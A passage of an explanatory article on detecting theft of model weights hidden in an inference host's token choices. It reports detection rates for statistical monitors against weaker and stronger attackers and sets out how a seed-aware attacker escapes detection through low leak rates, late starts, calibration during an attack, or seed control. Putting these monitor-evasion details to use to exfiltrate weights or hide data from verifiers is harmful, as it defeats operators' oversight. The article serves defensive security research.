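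If the host is honest and triggers the event 10% of the time, the average factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the evidence doesn't grow on average. It behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and plays only fair games. The gambler's chance of ever having 200 dollars is at most 1 in 200, however long they play. Statisticians call this kind of running evidence an e-process.

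Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues average the evidence from the seven events and raise an alarm when the average reaches 200, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 0.5%. They allow another 0.5% for the chance that an estimate of *q* is too low, for an overall bound of 1%. The bound covers the whole monitoring period, so the operator can check the evidence after every response and stop at any time.

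### Detected and missed leaks

The researchers tested the e-process against two attackers. The weaker, seed-blind attacker doesn't know the seed, so it can't tell which token the verifier expects. The stronger, seed-aware attacker knows the expected token and deviates only where the choice was nearly tied, as an honest host might. The researchers ran the stronger attack at three rates per model. For each setting, they drew 1,000 streams of 250 responses from a fixed set of 250.

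| Model | Weaker attacker: bits per token | Median responses to alarm | Stronger attacker: bits per token | Streams with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.10 | 6 | 0.007 / 0.018 / 0.036 | 0% / 46% / 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.16 | 10 | 0.010 / 0.024 / 0.046 | 0% / 0% / 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.18 | 9 | 0.010 / 0.026 / 0.047 | 5.6% / 100% / 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.12 | 14 | 0.007 / 0.017 / 0.030 | 0% / 0% / 0% |

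Every stream from the weaker attacker raised an alarm, and no honest stream did. Against the stronger attacker, detection depended on the leak rate and the model. OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. They produced three to four times as many mismatches per token in honest streams as the other two models, which made the attacker harder to detect. The researchers suspect that small rounding differences change which parts of the model run, but four models are too few to establish this.

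The stronger attacker, who knows the seed, is also the more realistic one. A host normally needs the seed to choose its tokens, so an intruder who controls the host can read it. To hide the seed from the attacker, the operator would have to move the final choice of token to a separate machine.

A missed leak of 0.030 bits per token would carry about 0.66 GB a day out of the busy fleet. At that rate, stealing 1 TB of weights would take four years, or about three months if they were compressed 16-fold. But a 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 8,500 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens. A thief who already had an encrypted backup of the weights could open it with that key, so inference hosts shouldn't have access to backup keys.

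Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tested Rinberg and colleagues' three-class method, set to raise an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. It raised an alarm on 98% to 100% of honest streams and on none of the weaker attacker's streams. That attacker's tokens all ranked high among the model's candidates, so the method classed the attacker's mismatches as suspicious at worst.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the earlier method, because Rinberg and colleagues hadn't specified how to combine tokens over time. The honest test sets contained between 52,000 and 112,000 tokens. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, 5 to 11 tokens per set would be wrongly classified as dangerous, so an alarm triggered by the first one was almost certain to go off. A rule that reacted to an unusual number of suspicious tokens might have done better, but the researchers didn't test one.

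### Calibration and control of the seed

Some of the misses may be due to the small calibration set. If 12 of 125 honest responses trigger an event, the measured rate is 9.6%, but the cautious estimate *q* is about 21%. An attacker who triggers the event at a rate below *q* adds no lasting evidence. With 1,200 events in 12,500 responses, *q* would fall to about 10.5%. An operator can easily collect that many responses, and can also monitor far more than 250.

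An attack that starts late is harder to catch than the experiment suggests, because the simulated attackers leaked from the first response. The published rule sets λ from the average of all earlier responses and leaves it at zero while that average is below *q*. Suppose *q* is 10% and a host triggers an event in 5% of its first 10,000 responses, then an attack raises the rate to 40%. The evidence would not start to grow until the average passed 10%, almost 1,700 responses into the attack. Restarting the test regularly would shorten the delay, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

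The 1% bound also depends on calibration with honest traffic. If the attacker is already active during calibration, the leak becomes part of the normal mismatch rate, as it does when an operator refits the byte model to compromised hosts. A new model version, different hardware or a change in customers' prompts may also require new calibration. The host in the experiment handled one request at a time, but a busy server handles many at once, which probably causes more mismatches in honest traffic and makes a leak harder to detect.

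The attacker must not be able to influence the seed. An attacker who can choose seeds, or discard answers until a convenient one appears, can hide information in answers that the verifier reproduces perfectly. The gateway should therefore create the seeds, refuse seeds from clients and limit how often a host may restart an answer. Rinberg and colleagues also advise against giving clients log-probabilities. The decoders that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues assumed need log-probabilities, although an attacker could send data at a lower rate without them.

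### Which check catches which failure

The checks cover different failures, assuming that the gateway, the byte counters and the verifier are all trustworthy.

| What the attacker does | Byte model with trusted counts | Gateway's recount | Inference verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends extra bytes alongside genuine answers | Surplus | No difference | No difference |
| Reports tokens it never delivered | No effect on the prediction | Differs from the host's report | No difference |
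| Sends weights written out as text in place of an answer | No surplus | No difference | Mismatches at nearly every position |
| Changes a few word choices in a fluent answer | No surplus | No difference | Detectable if the changes are frequent enough |

Inference verification also needs the byte comparison because the verifier re-runs only responses in the log. A host could answer every customer honestly, pass every re-run and still send the weights over another connection, a transfer that only the byte count would reveal.
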